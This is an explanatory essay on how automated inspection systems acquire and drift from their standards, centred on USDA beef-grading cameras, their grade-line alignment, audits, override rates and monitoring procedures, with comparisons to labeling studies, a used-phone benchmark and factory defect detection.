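### How the beef cameras got their grade lines

In 1978, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that beef grading varied across the country and recommended research into instruments. USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service, which employs the beef graders, set its requirements for cameras in *Instrument Grading Systems for Beef Carcasses* (2006), and two camera systems won approval that year. The systems had to predict the marbling scores of a five-member expert panel while running at production speed, according to a study summary from Beef Research, a site that carries research for the National Cattlemen's Beef Association. In further tests, USDA's field graders gave the same carcasses higher scores than the cameras did.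 A plant that switched to cameras would have sold fewer carcasses as Choice or Prime, so the packers didn't switch.

*FSIS' and AMS' Field-Level Workforce Challenges* (2013), a report by USDA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, describes three studies of where the grade lines should fall. In the first, AMS experts graded thousands of carcass images, and the resulting lines were within five points of USDA's own scale. In the second, the beef industry and the camera makers analyzed the industry's data and proposed lower lines. In the third, AMS had experts grade the images from the industry's study. The lines AMS chose resembled the results of these studies but matched none of them.

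| Grade | USDA scale | Expert lines, 2006 | Lines adopted by 2009 | Lowered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 700 | 695 | 638 | 57 |
| Choice | 400 | 395 | 381 | 14 |
| Select | 300 | 295 | 283 | 12 |

A carcass with a camera score of 650 had enough marbling only for Choice under the 2006 cutoffs, but enough for Prime under the new ones. Beef Research reports that officials aligned the cameras with the field graders after comparing grades on more than 400,000 carcasses. Official camera grading began in September 2009.

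USDA lowered its standard compared with the expert panel's reading, but the new lines changed little compared with the grades that plants had been putting on beef. The cameras already matched the panel, so the gap between cameras and field graders arose because the graders were more generous than the experts. The written standard can't settle whether USDA lowered it, because it describes degrees of marbling in words and photographs and gives no rule for converting an image into a score.

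The finished cameras combined the standards of two groups. Their scores still ranked carcasses much as the experts would, but the cutoffs between grades came from the field graders' habits. An engineer does the same thing by training an automated paint inspector on a senior expert's labels and then adjusting the threshold until the production line rejects as many panels as before.

Those habits also changed over time. Jang and colleagues' estimates suggest that cameras matched to the graders of 2005 would have been far more lenient about Choice than cameras matched to those of 2008, although changes in the cameras may explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues estimated the graders' cutoff for Prime at about 790, which conflicts with the official alignment, in which USDA lowered the line to 638 to agree with its graders. The official comparison covered over twenty times as many carcasses,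 so it deserves more weight here.

The packers had leverage because grading is voluntary. Plants pay USDA for it, and they could keep human graders instead of buying cameras. Few would have bought a camera that enforced the experts' reading. Consistency between plants was a better argument for matching the field graders, since only some plants would use cameras (about 40 percent of carcasses went through such plants by 2013) and the rest would keep human graders. With the 2006 lines, the same carcass could have been Choice in one plant and Prime in another, and a beef buyer would have had to ask how each plant graded.

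### The Inspector General's objections

The USDA Office of Inspector General accepted that any line between grades is partly a matter of judgment. It objected that the Agricultural Marketing Service had drawn these lines with heavy involvement from an industry that profits from higher grades, and without public comment. It warned that consumers might be overpaying by more than $375 million a year if the 2006 lines were more accurate.

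That figure was originally an estimate of sellers' losses. In a 2008 report, AMS had calculated that keeping the expert lines would cost sellers $14.33 per carcass, or $375 million for the 26.2 million carcasses graded in 2006. The auditors used the same amount as the possible overcharge to buyers. For a carcass of 800 to 900 pounds, $14.33 is less than two cents a pound.

The calculation has two weaknesses as an estimate of harm to consumers. First, if fewer carcasses qualified as Choice, Choice beef would become scarcer and probably more expensive, so buyers wouldn't save the whole amount. Second, field graders were already awarding the higher grades before 2009, so any overpayment had gone on for years before the new lines continued it.

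The auditors also criticized the third study because AMS had shown its graders the camera's score before they gave their own. This could have biased the result in either direction. Graders who saw the cameras' original low scores would tend to lower their own, which would weaken the case for moving the lines. Seeing scores already adjusted to the industry's proposal would have strengthened it. The flaw makes the study unreliable, but the auditors didn't specify which scores the graders saw, so it is unclear whom the bias favored.

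Other findings concerned what happened after USDA had set the lines. Graders could overrule a camera's marbling score only if they thought it was off by at least 100 points, a full degree of marbling. A grader who saw a carcass as 470 had to accept a camera score of 375, and with it the grade of Select. Several graders found this frustrating, and even one industry representative wanted them to have more freedom. (USDA later cut the tolerance to 40 points, according to *Post Implementation Override Study* (Yates and Horne, 2016).)

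Plants had more room to choose, because they could photograph a carcass again and keep the highest score. AMS limited them to three repeat images, mainly to save its graders' time. Keeping the highest score makes grading more lenient in practice, even if the grade line stays the same. Suppose a carcass's images score an average of 5 points below a grade line, with a standard deviation of 10, roughly the most that USDA's current approval test allows. One image has a 31 percent chance of reaching the line. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four allowed images reaches it is 77 percent.

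Some plants also used two standards. Certified Angus Beef, a premium brand, requires a marbling score of at least 500. These plants let the camera decide which carcasses were Choice and then asked human graders to rescore carcasses for the brand. An AMS official estimated that this gained them 2 to 3 percent more qualifying carcasses. The USDA Office of Inspector General called it a "double grading standard" and wanted AMS to pick one standard.

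### The replies

AMS agreed to have independent experts review the system, including the rules on overrides, repeat images and Angus beef, and to publish a summary. In its written reply, AMS disputed the auditors' estimate of $40,000 in unbilled interest but didn't address the $375 million.

The American Meat Science Association carried out the review. *Review of Instrument Augmented Assessment of USDA Beef Carcass Quality Grades Paper* (2014), the announcement in The National Provisioner, names three authors, all members of the association. One of them, John Scanga, had co-written *Establishing an appropriate mode of comparison for measuring the performance of marbling* (Moore, Bass and colleagues, 2010), a study of how to judge the cameras' scores. The auditors had suggested a committee of academics, scientists and consumer advocates. Experts on beef cameras will often have worked on them,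 but a consumer advocate would have been easier to call independent.

The review concluded that cameras are much more consistent than human graders, reduce differences between graders and between plants, and sort carcasses into groups with the expected eating quality. It recommended wider use. The findings on consistency don't settle the dispute over where to set the Prime line, since a camera is exactly as consistent with the line at 638 as at 695. But consistency does serve one of the purposes of grading. In *United States Standards for Grades of Carcass Beef* (2014), AMS describes grades as a way to divide beef into uniform groups so that buyers and sellers can trade more easily. A buyer who knows what Choice has meant for years can do business wherever the line is set, as long as it doesn't move.

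The same notice invited public comments on the review, and AMS received 21, seven of them about instruments. Five of the seven favored using instruments, one asked USDA to keep the existing marbling lines, and one wanted it to reappraise the Prime line. In *United States Standards for Grades of Carcass Beef* (2016), AMS made only administrative changes and left the Prime line as it was. Under the revised text, USDA uses photographs and "other objective aids or devices" in the correct interpretation of the standard. This is somewhat circular, because USDA aligned the cameras with its graders and now uses the cameras to help determine what correct grading is.

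The written standard is under review again. Wallace (2026) reports in *USDA reviews beef grades, rescinds Biden-era rules* that AMS is asking for public input after the American Wagyu Association, which represents breeders of heavily marbled cattle, petitioned it to consider additional degrees of marbling.

### Eating quality on either side of the lines

USDA's quality grades are meant to identify differences in "eating satisfaction", so in principle, tasting steaks could show which grade lines serve that purpose better. Some people saw the 2009 alignment as a reduction in standards. According to the Beef Research summary, a sensory study was commissioned to address their concerns, but the summary doesn't name the sponsor. The site's connection to the cattlemen's association, a trade group for producers, is a reason to read its conclusions with some care.

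Researchers selected 718 carcasses from plants in Colorado, Kansas, Nebraska and Texas to represent seven degrees of marbling. They aged strip loin steaks for 14 days and gave them to a trained panel, which rated juiciness, tenderness and flavor and then the overall experience on a scale of 0 to 15. A rating of 7.5 or more counted as positive.

| Marbling | Grade | Steaks with a positive rating |
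|---|---|---|
| Traces | below Select | 15% |
| Slight | Select | 29% |
| Small | Choice | 62% |
| Modest and Moderate | Choice | 80–90% |
| Slightly and Moderately Abundant | Prime | 98–99% |

Marbling scores explained 61 percent of the variation in the overall ratings. The researchers also graded the carcasses with both the 2006 and the 2009 lines. Either way, the grades differed clearly in juiciness, tenderness and flavor, with little discernible difference between the two sets. According to the summary, this strongly supports camera grading as USDA introduced it.

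The tasters' ratings are good evidence that the grades still sort beef by eating quality, but weaker evidence about where the lines belong, because most carcasses get the same grade under the old and new lines. The dispute concerns only the carcasses between those lines, and an average over a whole grade mixes them with many others. Suppose tasters like 98 percent of Prime steaks, and the line then moves to admit disputed carcasses, whose steaks they like 85 percent of the time. If those carcasses make up a fifth of the new grade, the figure for Prime as a whole falls only to about 95 percent.

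The table allows a rough estimate for carcasses right at the line. If the share of positive ratings rises evenly from the middle of one degree to the middle of the next, a steak at a score of 395 has about a 44 percent chance of pleasing the tasters, and one at 381 has about a 39 percent chance. For Prime, Meat+Poultry's *Marbling contributes to beef eating experience* gives 82 to 88 percent for Modest and Moderate marbling, which implies a drop from about 92 percent at 695 to about 87 percent at 638. So the lowest-scoring steak that qualifies for either grade became about five percentage points less likely to please the tasters. This is a real loss, though smaller than the difference between most neighboring degrees.

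How much the choice of line affects a grade depends on how many carcasses score between the two lines. The study picked carcasses to cover all seven degrees, but in an ordinary plant, few score high. If camera scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 100, about 0.7 percent of carcasses would reach 695 and 3 percent would reach 638. With the line at 638, roughly three in four Prime carcasses would be ones that would not qualify at 695.

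Eating quality improves steadily with marbling, so the table shows no natural cutoff at 395 or 381. Somebody still has to decide how likely a Choice steak should be to please. Outcomes are more useful for judging who measures best. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association (2003) reported that a camera system called VBG2000 accounted for 74 percent of the variation in carcasses' yield of saleable meat, compared with 67 percent for USDA's graders on the line and 77 percent for expert graders. Those figures would support taking the rankings from experts or cameras instead of line graders. But overestimating every carcass by the same amount wouldn't change a grader's percentage, so the comparison can't show who has the right cutoff.

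### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

The wording of the question can also change what graders count as a defect. An engineer might ask them whether a panel has a noticeable scratch, then program the machine to reject every panel that does. Or the engineer might show them the rule against noticeable scratches and ask whether the panel breaks it. Logically, the two procedures should give the same labels.

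Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people who check an item for prohibited features and people who judge whether it breaks the rule don't produce the same labels. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had two groups of 20 online workers label each one. One group saw the list of features but not the rule, and said which features were present. The researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. The other group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

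The group that looked for features produced more violations than the other group. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs, and it was often larger on contested items. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the feature labels disagreed, 63 percent got significantly different labels from the two groups. Telling the group that looked for features how the labels would be used, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

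A gap of this size can reverse a majority vote. If 60 percent of graders say a panel has a noticeable scratch but only 45 percent say it breaks the rule, the panel counts as defective under the first question and good under the second.

Models trained on feature labels learned to judge more harshly than people who applied the rule, and they lost as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 percent of their training labels had been corrupted. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. In signal detection theory, the criterion *k* rises when false rejects do more harm.

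It is uncertain whether this happens in factories. The participants were online workers applying made-up rules about other people's meals and pets, and Balagopalan and colleagues call for tests with experts. A grader who rejects a panel isn't accusing anyone, and the inspectors of nuclear weapons parts erred toward rejection even when they were giving verdicts. The gap could therefore be smaller or even reversed where missed defects are the greater fear. A USDA grader with a producer waiting for the result is in a position more like that of the participants.

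The risk is greatest when a firm reuses labels collected for another purpose. In the bridge photographs of Farronato and colleagues, annotators marked where the damage was but didn't decide whether it needed repair. A city that sent out a crew whenever a model trained on these labels found a crack would be treating a description of damage as a judgment that it needs repair. More detailed instructions for outlining cracks would make the labels more uniform, but the labels still wouldn't show which cracks need repair. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish the exact question they asked, and that users test a model on judgments made in the setting where it will be used. A paint shop could find out in an afternoon how much the wording matters by asking half of its graders for a description and the other half for a judgment.

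### Two records for one phone

A dataset can also keep two standards side by side. *PhoneValue-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for used phones, which firms often buy based on a seller's photographs. Each of its 335 orders has two reference records. For the cosmetic record, annotators used the photographs to mark where the scratches and cracks are and how severe they look. The operational record comes from diagnostic screenshots and intake forms, and includes the model, the storage capacity, the grade staff assigned, and problems such as water damage or a lock that prevents resale.

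The two records disagree about severity on 12.1 percent of orders, or about 41 phones. A dataset with one label per phone would have to drop one of the verdicts, and later users wouldn't know which. Here, a system earns up to 51 points for agreeing with the cosmetic record and up to 22 for agreeing with the operational one.

| System | Cosmetic | Operational | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueAgent, a purpose-built system | 97.0 | 54.1 | 84.1 |
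| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given photographs and instructions | 78.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 |

The combined score leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. ValueAgent's advantage over Gemini is almost entirely in cosmetic inspection, and it had access to repair records and a separate defect detector that Gemini lacked. It matched every reference defect on the phones, and Deng and colleagues want someone to check the annotations because the result was perfect. Yet it never reproduced the grade that staff had written down. The test required the exact wording, so much of this failure may be due to differences in vocabulary. When the scoring translated the annotators' severity classes into the system's categories and gave half credit for near misses, ValueAgent got 75 percent of the points.

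The system's price was within 10 percent of the warehouse's own quote on 71 percent of the orders that received a quote, and the combined score correlated only moderately with pricing (0.48). The warehouse's quote is the buyer's figure and may differ from the phone's resale price.

Keeping two records makes conflicts visible, but somebody still has to decide which one determines the price. In ValueAgent, signs of a problem can only lower a grade, so evidence of water damage in a repair record overrides a flawless photograph, never the other way around. The scoring table also places a severe scratch below a crack, which some sellers might dispute. The rules are modeled on a warehouse's practice, and the seller who receives the offer has no part in writing them.

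In 2025, the car rental company Hertz began using scanners from UVeye, a maker of vehicle inspection systems, to look for damage on its cars. A customer who has to pay for a scuff didn't help decide how small a scuff counts, although a scan at pickup can also protect the customer by showing which marks were already there. Beef buyers have little more say. The USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service updated the requirements for beef-grading cameras in 2020 and 2021 with a committee of academics, beef processors, the cattlemen's association and USDA staff.

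### What each way of learning brings in

The beef cameras took their standard from people's grades. Machines can also learn from good items alone or follow written criteria, and each method tends to result in a different standard.

| The machine learns from | Standard it tends to acquire | What it would take from the paint line |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples | the labelers' working standard | about 4 mm, with majority labels |
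| Good items only | whatever the firm accepted in the past | a blurred limit somewhere below 8 mm |
| Written criteria | the text, plus the model's own reading of it | unknown until someone tests it |

Labels increasingly pass on a working standard indirectly, through other models. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* describes a dataset of more than a million defect images from 47 companies and organizations. Experts annotated 15 percent of them in detail, and two models labeled the rest, with experts reviewing the results. Three inspection experts later relabeled a sample of 6,000 images as a check. This is a sensible way to label a million images, but a factory that trains a model on them gets the experts' standard as reproduced by two other models. The images also come from firms that may have disagreed about what counts as a defect.

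A machine trained only on items that graders passed ends up enforcing a mixture of the graders' limits. Suppose the five paint-line graders each handled an equal share of the panels. The training set will contain every panel with a 1 mm scratch, four-fifths of those with 2 mm scratches, two-fifths with 4 mm scratches and one-fifth with 7 mm scratches. The machine flags what was rare in its training set, so its limit depends on how often each grader worked and how common long scratches were, and nobody at the firm chose that limit.

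Written criteria vary in how much they leave the model to interpret. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) gives "missing capacitor" and "discolored solder joint" as descriptions that let a vision-language model find defects without examples. The first needs little interpretation, but the second doesn't specify how much discoloration is acceptable. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of inspection methods, describes language as a weak substitute for a product's design data and for stored examples of normal parts.

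A vision-language model can also miss defects that the standard covers because shrinking the image removes detail. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that most of these models shrink images to 336 pixels across or fewer. At 336 pixels, an inspection photograph 640 pixels across loses nearly half its width, and a scratch 3 pixels wide becomes about 1.6 pixels wide. The model can then apply a rule against "any visible scratch" only to scratches that are still visible in the smaller image. Models that accept larger images avoid this problem. The same paper warns of fluent inspection reports that give the wrong urgency rating or cite procedures that don't exist. A wrong urgency rating applies the wrong standard of severity, and fluent writing makes the error harder to notice.

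The phone test shows how much a short written scheme leaves open. Deng and colleagues gave 14 general models the photographs and a set of instructions that included five severity grades, from "mint" to "scrap". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them overall, earned 42 percent of the points for choosing the right grade, even with half credit for near misses. It scored 85 percent on reading the phone's model from a screen. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones surely see more, but a model can't learn from better vision where this particular warehouse sets the limit of minor wear.

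Example pictures can fill some of the gap. *Vision-Language In-Context Learning Driven Few-Shot Visual Inspection Model* (Ueno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on web pictures of good and defective products. For each new product, the model receives one example picture and a text explaining the inspection criteria. On a standard collection of product photographs, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.804 with the reference labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of rejections that are correct, was 0.950. The correlation is more informative, because F1 can be high simply because defects are common. If seven in ten test items were defective, a machine that rejected everything would have an F1 of 0.82 and no correlation. The method needs very little data from the factory, but the model's standard for a defect comes partly from whoever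 posted and sorted the web pictures.

A firm can find out which standard its machine enforces without knowing how the machine learned. It can prepare panels with scratches from 1 to 9 mm, run them through the machine and note where the verdict changes from pass to fail. A change at 4 mm would mean the machine enforces the graders' working standard, and a change at 2 mm would mean it enforces the experts' reading of the contract. A change at 6 mm would mean it rejects only the panels that will rust. The firm should repeat the test on different paint colors and near the edges, in case the limit varies.

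## How can an auditor tell that the machine has drifted?

Suppose the paint firm runs its test panels and finds that the machine rejects panels with scratches of 4 mm or more. A year later, the machine rejects 3 percent of panels instead of 5. The painters may have become more careful, the lens may be too dirty to show faint scratches, or a software update may have raised the limit. The firm can't tell which of these happened from the rejection rate alone.

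*Drift* is a change over time in the standard the machine enforces, or in the gap between that standard and the intended one. A machine can therefore drift without changing. If it enforces a 4 mm limit and the buyer and producer agree on a new limit of 3 mm, it becomes 1 mm too lenient unless someone adjusts it.

Every check holds some things fixed and lets others vary, so an auditor needs several.

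| What has moved | A check that detects it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | experts grade old and new items, mixed and undated | rerunning old images |
| The camera or lighting | test cards, or a second camera | old images fed straight to the software |
| The software | old images fed straight to the software | a second camera with the same update |
| The reference graders | the same graders rescore old items | comparing the machine with their latest scores |
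| The people who override | regrading without sight of the machine's score | the override rate |
| The intended standard | comparing the machine's limit with the latest rulings | any comparison with old references |

If the reference graders become stricter, an auditor who compares the machine with their latest scores will find a gap and wrongly blame the machine. If the firm also retrains the machine on those scores, the auditor won't find a gap.

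*Hidden Reliability Risks in Automated Inspection Systems* (Niazi, 2026) lists some mundane causes of drift: dust, vibration, changes in lighting, miscalibrated sensors and settings that operators change without recording it. An auditor can check for unrecorded changes in minutes by comparing the current settings with the approved ones.

### Old images and second cameras

The easiest way to test the software is to give it the same photographs again. USDA's *Meat Grading Instrument Monitoring Procedures*, an undated draft, describes how this could work for beef cameras. USDA would keep at least 400 images with known marbling scores and send each plant 20 of them, chosen at random, every two weeks. The plant would have an hour to return its software's scores. If these didn't match the known scores, the plant would have to go back to traditional grading until it could prove that nobody had altered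 the software.

Twenty images are enough to detect a change that affects most carcasses. If a change affected only one image in 20, a random set of 20 would contain no affected images 36 percent of the time.

Stored images bypass the camera, so they can't reveal a dirty lens or a fading lamp. To catch these problems, plants photograph printed cards with low, medium and high marbling before each shift, and they may use the camera only if the readings are within tolerance. In the 464 sets of readings that Yates and Horne analyzed, none was more than 20 units from its target. But the cards are always clean and flat, so they don't test how the camera handles bone dust on the meat or a crooked cut.

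A plant with a second camera can test for drift on real carcasses. Under the draft, a plant would photograph at least 200 carcass sides a month with each pair of its cameras. The scores should have an R² above 0.95, meaning that one camera's scores explain more than 95 percent of the variation in the other's, and the standard deviation of the residuals should be below 20 units. A constant difference between the cameras' scores changes neither statistic. If one camera scores three carcasses 350, 420 and 510 and the other scores them 390, 460 and 550, the R² is 1 and the standard deviation is zero, although the scores are 40 units apart. The plant would also need to report the average difference.

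With only two cameras, it is unclear which one has drifted. Comparing them with a third usually identifies it, but not if all three received the same faulty update.

### A yearly test with a 40-unit allowance

The draft also includes a yearly check in which three USDA experts would score 300 carcass sides. The camera's average difference from their scores could be up to 40 units in either direction, compared with a limit of 10 at approval. USDA's *Instrument Installation Process* (2024) applies the limit of 10 again when a plant installs a camera, using at least 500 sides. The draft would therefore have let a camera drift well beyond the limit it had met at approval and installation.

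In the mix of carcasses that USDA requires for approval, 600 of every 2,000 have marbling scores from 400 to 499. If those scores are spread evenly, a camera that reads 40 units low will put 240 of the 600 below the Choice line, which is 12 percent of all carcasses. A camera that reads 40 units high will lift 8 percent of all carcasses into Choice, because fewer carcasses lie just below the line. At the mid-2000s discount of about $10 per hundred pounds, an 800-pound carcass loses about $80 in value when it drops to Select. In a plant that grades 5,000 carcasses a day, the low camera would cost sellers who are paid by grade up to $48,000 a day.

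The test doesn't need the allowance to account for chance. The draft permits the differences between camera and experts to have a standard deviation of 45 units. With 300 sides, the standard error of the average difference is 45/√300, or 2.6 units, so the test could reliably detect a shift of 10.

Two other features make the test easier to pass. It drops any carcass on which one expert's score is more than 30 units from the experts' average, while the limit in the approval test is 50. Scores of 400, 400 and 450 would count in the approval test but not in this one. USDA would also give the plant at least a week's notice of the test and identify the camera one business day before, leaving enough time to clean it.

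USDA does not seem to have adopted the draft. Provisioner's *USDA proposes revisions to the procedures related to red meat instrument grading* (2023) reports that USDA's January proposals included guidance for continual monitoring inside plants. A year later, USDA (2024) announced that comments had made revisions necessary, and listed the monitoring procedure under a new number, QAD 513. The final version of QAD 513, USDA's *Data Requirements* (2024), does not require known images, paired cameras or a yearly expert test, though USDA may still run some of these tests. The draft's number, QAD 516, now belongs to a different program, and USDA's list of beef instrument procedures does not include the draft.

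QAD 513 instead requires plants to send USDA a record of each carcass every working day, with the marbling score and the numbers identifying the camera, its operator and the grader. For each override, they add the size of the disagreement and an image of the ribeye. USDA says the totals it used to collect weren't detailed enough to find the cause of a problem. With the new records, an auditor can see whether overrides have risen on one camera regardless of who is grading, which points to the camera, or for one grader on every camera, which points to the grader. The records are less useful for carcasses that the camera and the grader both got wrong, because nobody overrode those.

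### Looking in the pile that passed

Factories often re-inspect the parts a machine rejects, because rejected parts cost money and some may be salvageable, but they have less reason to re-inspect the parts it passes.

Suppose the paint firm's limit is 4 mm, and 500 of 10,000 panels have scratches at least that long. The machine should reject all 500, but its limit has drifted to 6 mm, so it rejects only the 200 with the longest scratches. An auditor who re-inspects only the rejects will agree with the machine on all of them. The 300 defective panels it missed are among the 9,800 that passed. If the machine used to reject a few good panels as well, it probably passes them at the higher limit, so the audit results improve even though the machine misses more defects.

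A random sample of 100 passed panels would contain at least one of the escapes about 96 percent of the time. Detecting rarer escapes requires larger samples. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one passed panel in 1,000 is defective, the auditor has to inspect about 3,000 of them and find no defects.

The auditor can save work by inspecting a larger share of the panels where escapes are likely. Suppose 800 of the passed panels scored just under the decision threshold. The auditor inspects 200 of these and finds 50 defective, then inspects 100 of the other 9,000 and finds one. Each defective panel found in the first group represents four, and the one found in the second group represents 90, which gives an estimate of 290 escapes. The auditor shouldn't skip the second sample, since it is the only way to find defective panels that the machine scores as clearly good.

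Packing plants' requests for regrades have the same bias as an audit of rejects, because a plant has little reason to ask for a regrade when the grade is too high. GAO's *Department of Agriculture's Beef Grading*, the 1978 audit that led USDA to look into instruments, found that 21 percent of 2,215 carcasses in 29 plants had the wrong grade, and that most of the wrong grades were too high.

### Daily samples and surprise visits

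In 2013, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the department wanted its graders to work more as quality-control reviewers of the cameras. QAD 516, which USDA (2026) revised in May, goes further by having certified packing-plant employees apply the grades with a camera's help while a USDA grader checks samples.

In a plant that handles more than 2,200 cattle per shift, the normal sample is 200 carcasses. Up to 11 defects are acceptable, with a minor defect counting as half. If the sample has more, the plant moves to tightened review for three days, which allows at most nine defects in a sample of the same size. If it fails again, at least two USDA graders per shift take over the grading for a week and the plant pays their travel costs. After 20 good days in a row, the sample shrinks to 160. A separate review after grading checks up to 100 carcasses chosen at random from all grades.

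Escalating to tightened review works well against careless grading. A plant that makes full defects on 5 percent of carcasses will pass normal review on about 70 percent of days. Once it fails and moves to tightened review, it has about a 9 percent chance of passing all three days.

The definition of a defect is a bigger problem. A wrong grade counts as a marbling defect only if the USDA grader's score is at least 50 units past the grade line. For example, if the camera reads 400 and the plant stamps the carcass Choice, a USDA score of 360 does not make it a defect. Plant employees have to override the camera only when they differ from it by 40 units or more and the grade would change. So if a camera reads every carcass 30 units low and makes no other errors, nobody has to override it and the review finds no defects, though 9 percent of carcasses in the approval mix would drop from Choice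 to Select. Real cameras also make random errors, and the shift would push some of these past 50 units, so the review would detect part of the problem.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1184* (2017) requires unannounced checks by a body independent of the slaughterhouse and its graders, although a national authority that does the checks itself needn't be independent of the graders. Slaughterhouses that kill at least 150 adult cattle a week get at least two visits every three months, with at least 40 carcasses chosen at random each time, unless the member state has set another schedule based on a risk assessment. The inspectors test grading machines with a system of points and limits, as at approval, but the regulation doesn't give the numbers. The authorities may revoke a machine's approval if it fails to comply.

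Forty carcasses are enough to detect a large bias. If the machine's errors have a standard deviation of one subclass, the average error over 40 carcasses has a standard error of 0.16 subclasses, about half the bias that the approval test allows for conformation. Combining the results of eight visits a year reduces the standard error to about 0.06.

A national inspectorate can also drift as a whole. The regulation therefore sets up a committee of up to three experts from the Commission, one from the inspected country and eight from other member states, which regularly visits slaughterhouses in each country. The country drafts the program 60 days ahead, so it knows when the committee is coming. But if its inspectors had all become lenient together, they would find it hard to hide this from eight foreign colleagues.

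### What does a falling override rate mean?

Plants get data on overrides for free, and it is tempting to read a low rate as a sign of an accurate machine.

After USDA cut the minimum difference for an override to 40 units, Yates and Horne followed ten plants from October 2015 through March 2016. Graders overrode the camera's grade on 0.94 percent of 4,364,011 carcasses, and the weekly rate fell from 1.63 percent at the start to 0.81 percent at the end. Yates and Horne attribute the fall to the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people behave differently because they know they are being observed. They suggest that graders knew USDA was counting overrides, so they made more than usual at first and then went back to their habits.

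The graders may instead have learned to defer to the camera. It was usually right and disagreeing with it took effort, so after a few months they may have stopped looking closely.

Part of the fall may be due to an incomplete first week. The first figure is for the week beginning September 27, but recording started on October 1, so it covers three days at most. Measured from the first full week, when the rate was 1.22 percent, the fall is about a third instead of a half. A change in the cattle doesn't explain the rest. Graders moved fewer carcasses from Choice to Select as the share of Select carcasses shrank, but these downgrades also fell relative to the number of Select carcasses, from 4.8 to 2.7 percent. A change in the cameras' basic calibration is also an unlikely cause, because the test card readings had almost no relation to override rates.

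An auditor can learn more from the level of overrides than from their fall. *Examining the Impact of a Beef Marbling Tolerance of 40* (Yates, 2015) describes a trial the previous spring at four of the same ten plants. Headquarters staff reviewed 7,685 carcasses with the 40-unit rule and overrode the camera on 5.3 percent of them. That is more than five times the later rate, even without the few overrides that didn't change the grade. About 93 percent of the overrides were downgrades. Applying all the overrides would have lowered the price of an 800-pound carcass by an average of $4.66.

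The comparison is imperfect because the headquarters staff could see the camera's scores and were looking for errors. Only about 90 percent of their overrides met the 40-unit minimum. Their scores on the overridden carcasses mostly ended in 60, 70 or 80 and hardly ever in 90, which would make sense if they sometimes picked a score low enough to justify an override.

A rough calculation also suggests that the plant graders weren't scoring each carcass afresh. Suppose a grader scores carcasses without seeing the camera's score, and the differences between the two follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. An override needs a difference of at least 40 units and a grade line between the two scores. The share of carcasses that meet both conditions is about

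$$F\,\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{40}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *F* measures how many carcasses lie close to the grade lines. For the approval mix, *F* is about 0.0097. If *σ* is 35, the most that the approval test allows between camera and experts, the graders should override 7 percent of carcasses. To produce the actual rate of 0.94 percent, *σ* has to be about 20. The graders would have had to agree with the camera about as closely as the monitoring draft expected two cameras to agree with each other.

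The differences between plants suggest that graders are not that good, though some may be. Three of the ten plants had almost no upgrades, and in one of these, graders working two shifts a day made one upgrade in six months. Graders lowered 0.64 percent of carcasses from Prime to Choice in the plants with one shift, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 percent in plants with two. These gaps are more likely to come from local habits than from the cameras, though plants that rephotographed carcasses whenever the score seemed low would also have needed fewer upgrades.

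I think the low level of overrides is good evidence that graders deferred to the cameras to some extent. We still don't know whether they deferred more in March than in October, because either explanation would account for the same falling curve. The two explanations also overlap, since the habits the graders returned to may have been habits of deference.

A small experiment could separate these explanations. At the start and end of the period, graders would score a few hundred randomly chosen carcasses with the camera's display switched off. If their scores differed from the camera's as much in March as in October while overrides fell by a third, the graders were letting more disagreements go. USDA could also announce a new round of counting. If the Hawthorne explanation is right, overrides would jump again.

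### The camera that changed in 2017

Overrides did expose a real problem the following year. Nemetz's *USDA Says Graders Can Override Camera Errors* reports that an updated camera called the "Gig E" came into use in February 2017 and spread to nine plants that handled half of the country's grain-fed cattle. WLJ's *Changes come to grading cameras* (2017) dates the approval and most of the installations to that summer. USDA's graders noticed that the camera wasn't working as expected and began overriding it more often than usual.

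USDA adjusted the camera in late October. It made a second software change at the nine plants starting November 9, and let graders at all camera plants override a grade that was more than 20 units off, down from 40. Greg Ibach, the under secretary responsible for grading, told the industry that the effects on grading had been minor. A cattle broker quoted by WLJ said that packers now had to bid aggressively for better cattle, which implies that the camera had been grading too high. Neither report gives the size of the error or the number of carcasses it affected.

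The graders noticed the problem, but it took them and USDA months to correct a camera that was grading up to half of the supply. The change was also easier to notice because the graders had worked with the old camera and the new one arrived all at once. A camera whose scores drifted by 3 units a month would be harder to notice, especially for graders who had come to use those scores as a guide. Photographing the same few hundred carcasses with the old and new cameras in each plant before the switch would probably have revealed the problem in a day.

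Ibach wrote that the first adjustment realigned the camera with the previous technology. So the old camera had become the reference, eight years after USDA aligned cameras with its field graders.

The new override rule also made old and new override rates hard to compare. In the formula above, with *σ* at 20, lowering the minimum difference from 40 to 20 units raises the override rate from about 1 percent to nearly 5 percent, even if the camera and graders stay the same. An auditor should therefore count overrides above the same minimum in every period, which is possible now that plants record the size of each disagreement.

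### Twice as much Prime

The share of carcasses in each grade is public and easy to follow, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the cameras have drifted, because the cattle may have changed too. Wallace reports that Prime rose from 6.2 percent of carcasses in 2017 to 12.2 percent in 2025. USDA credits advances in genetics, feeding and husbandry, which have also made carcasses heavier.

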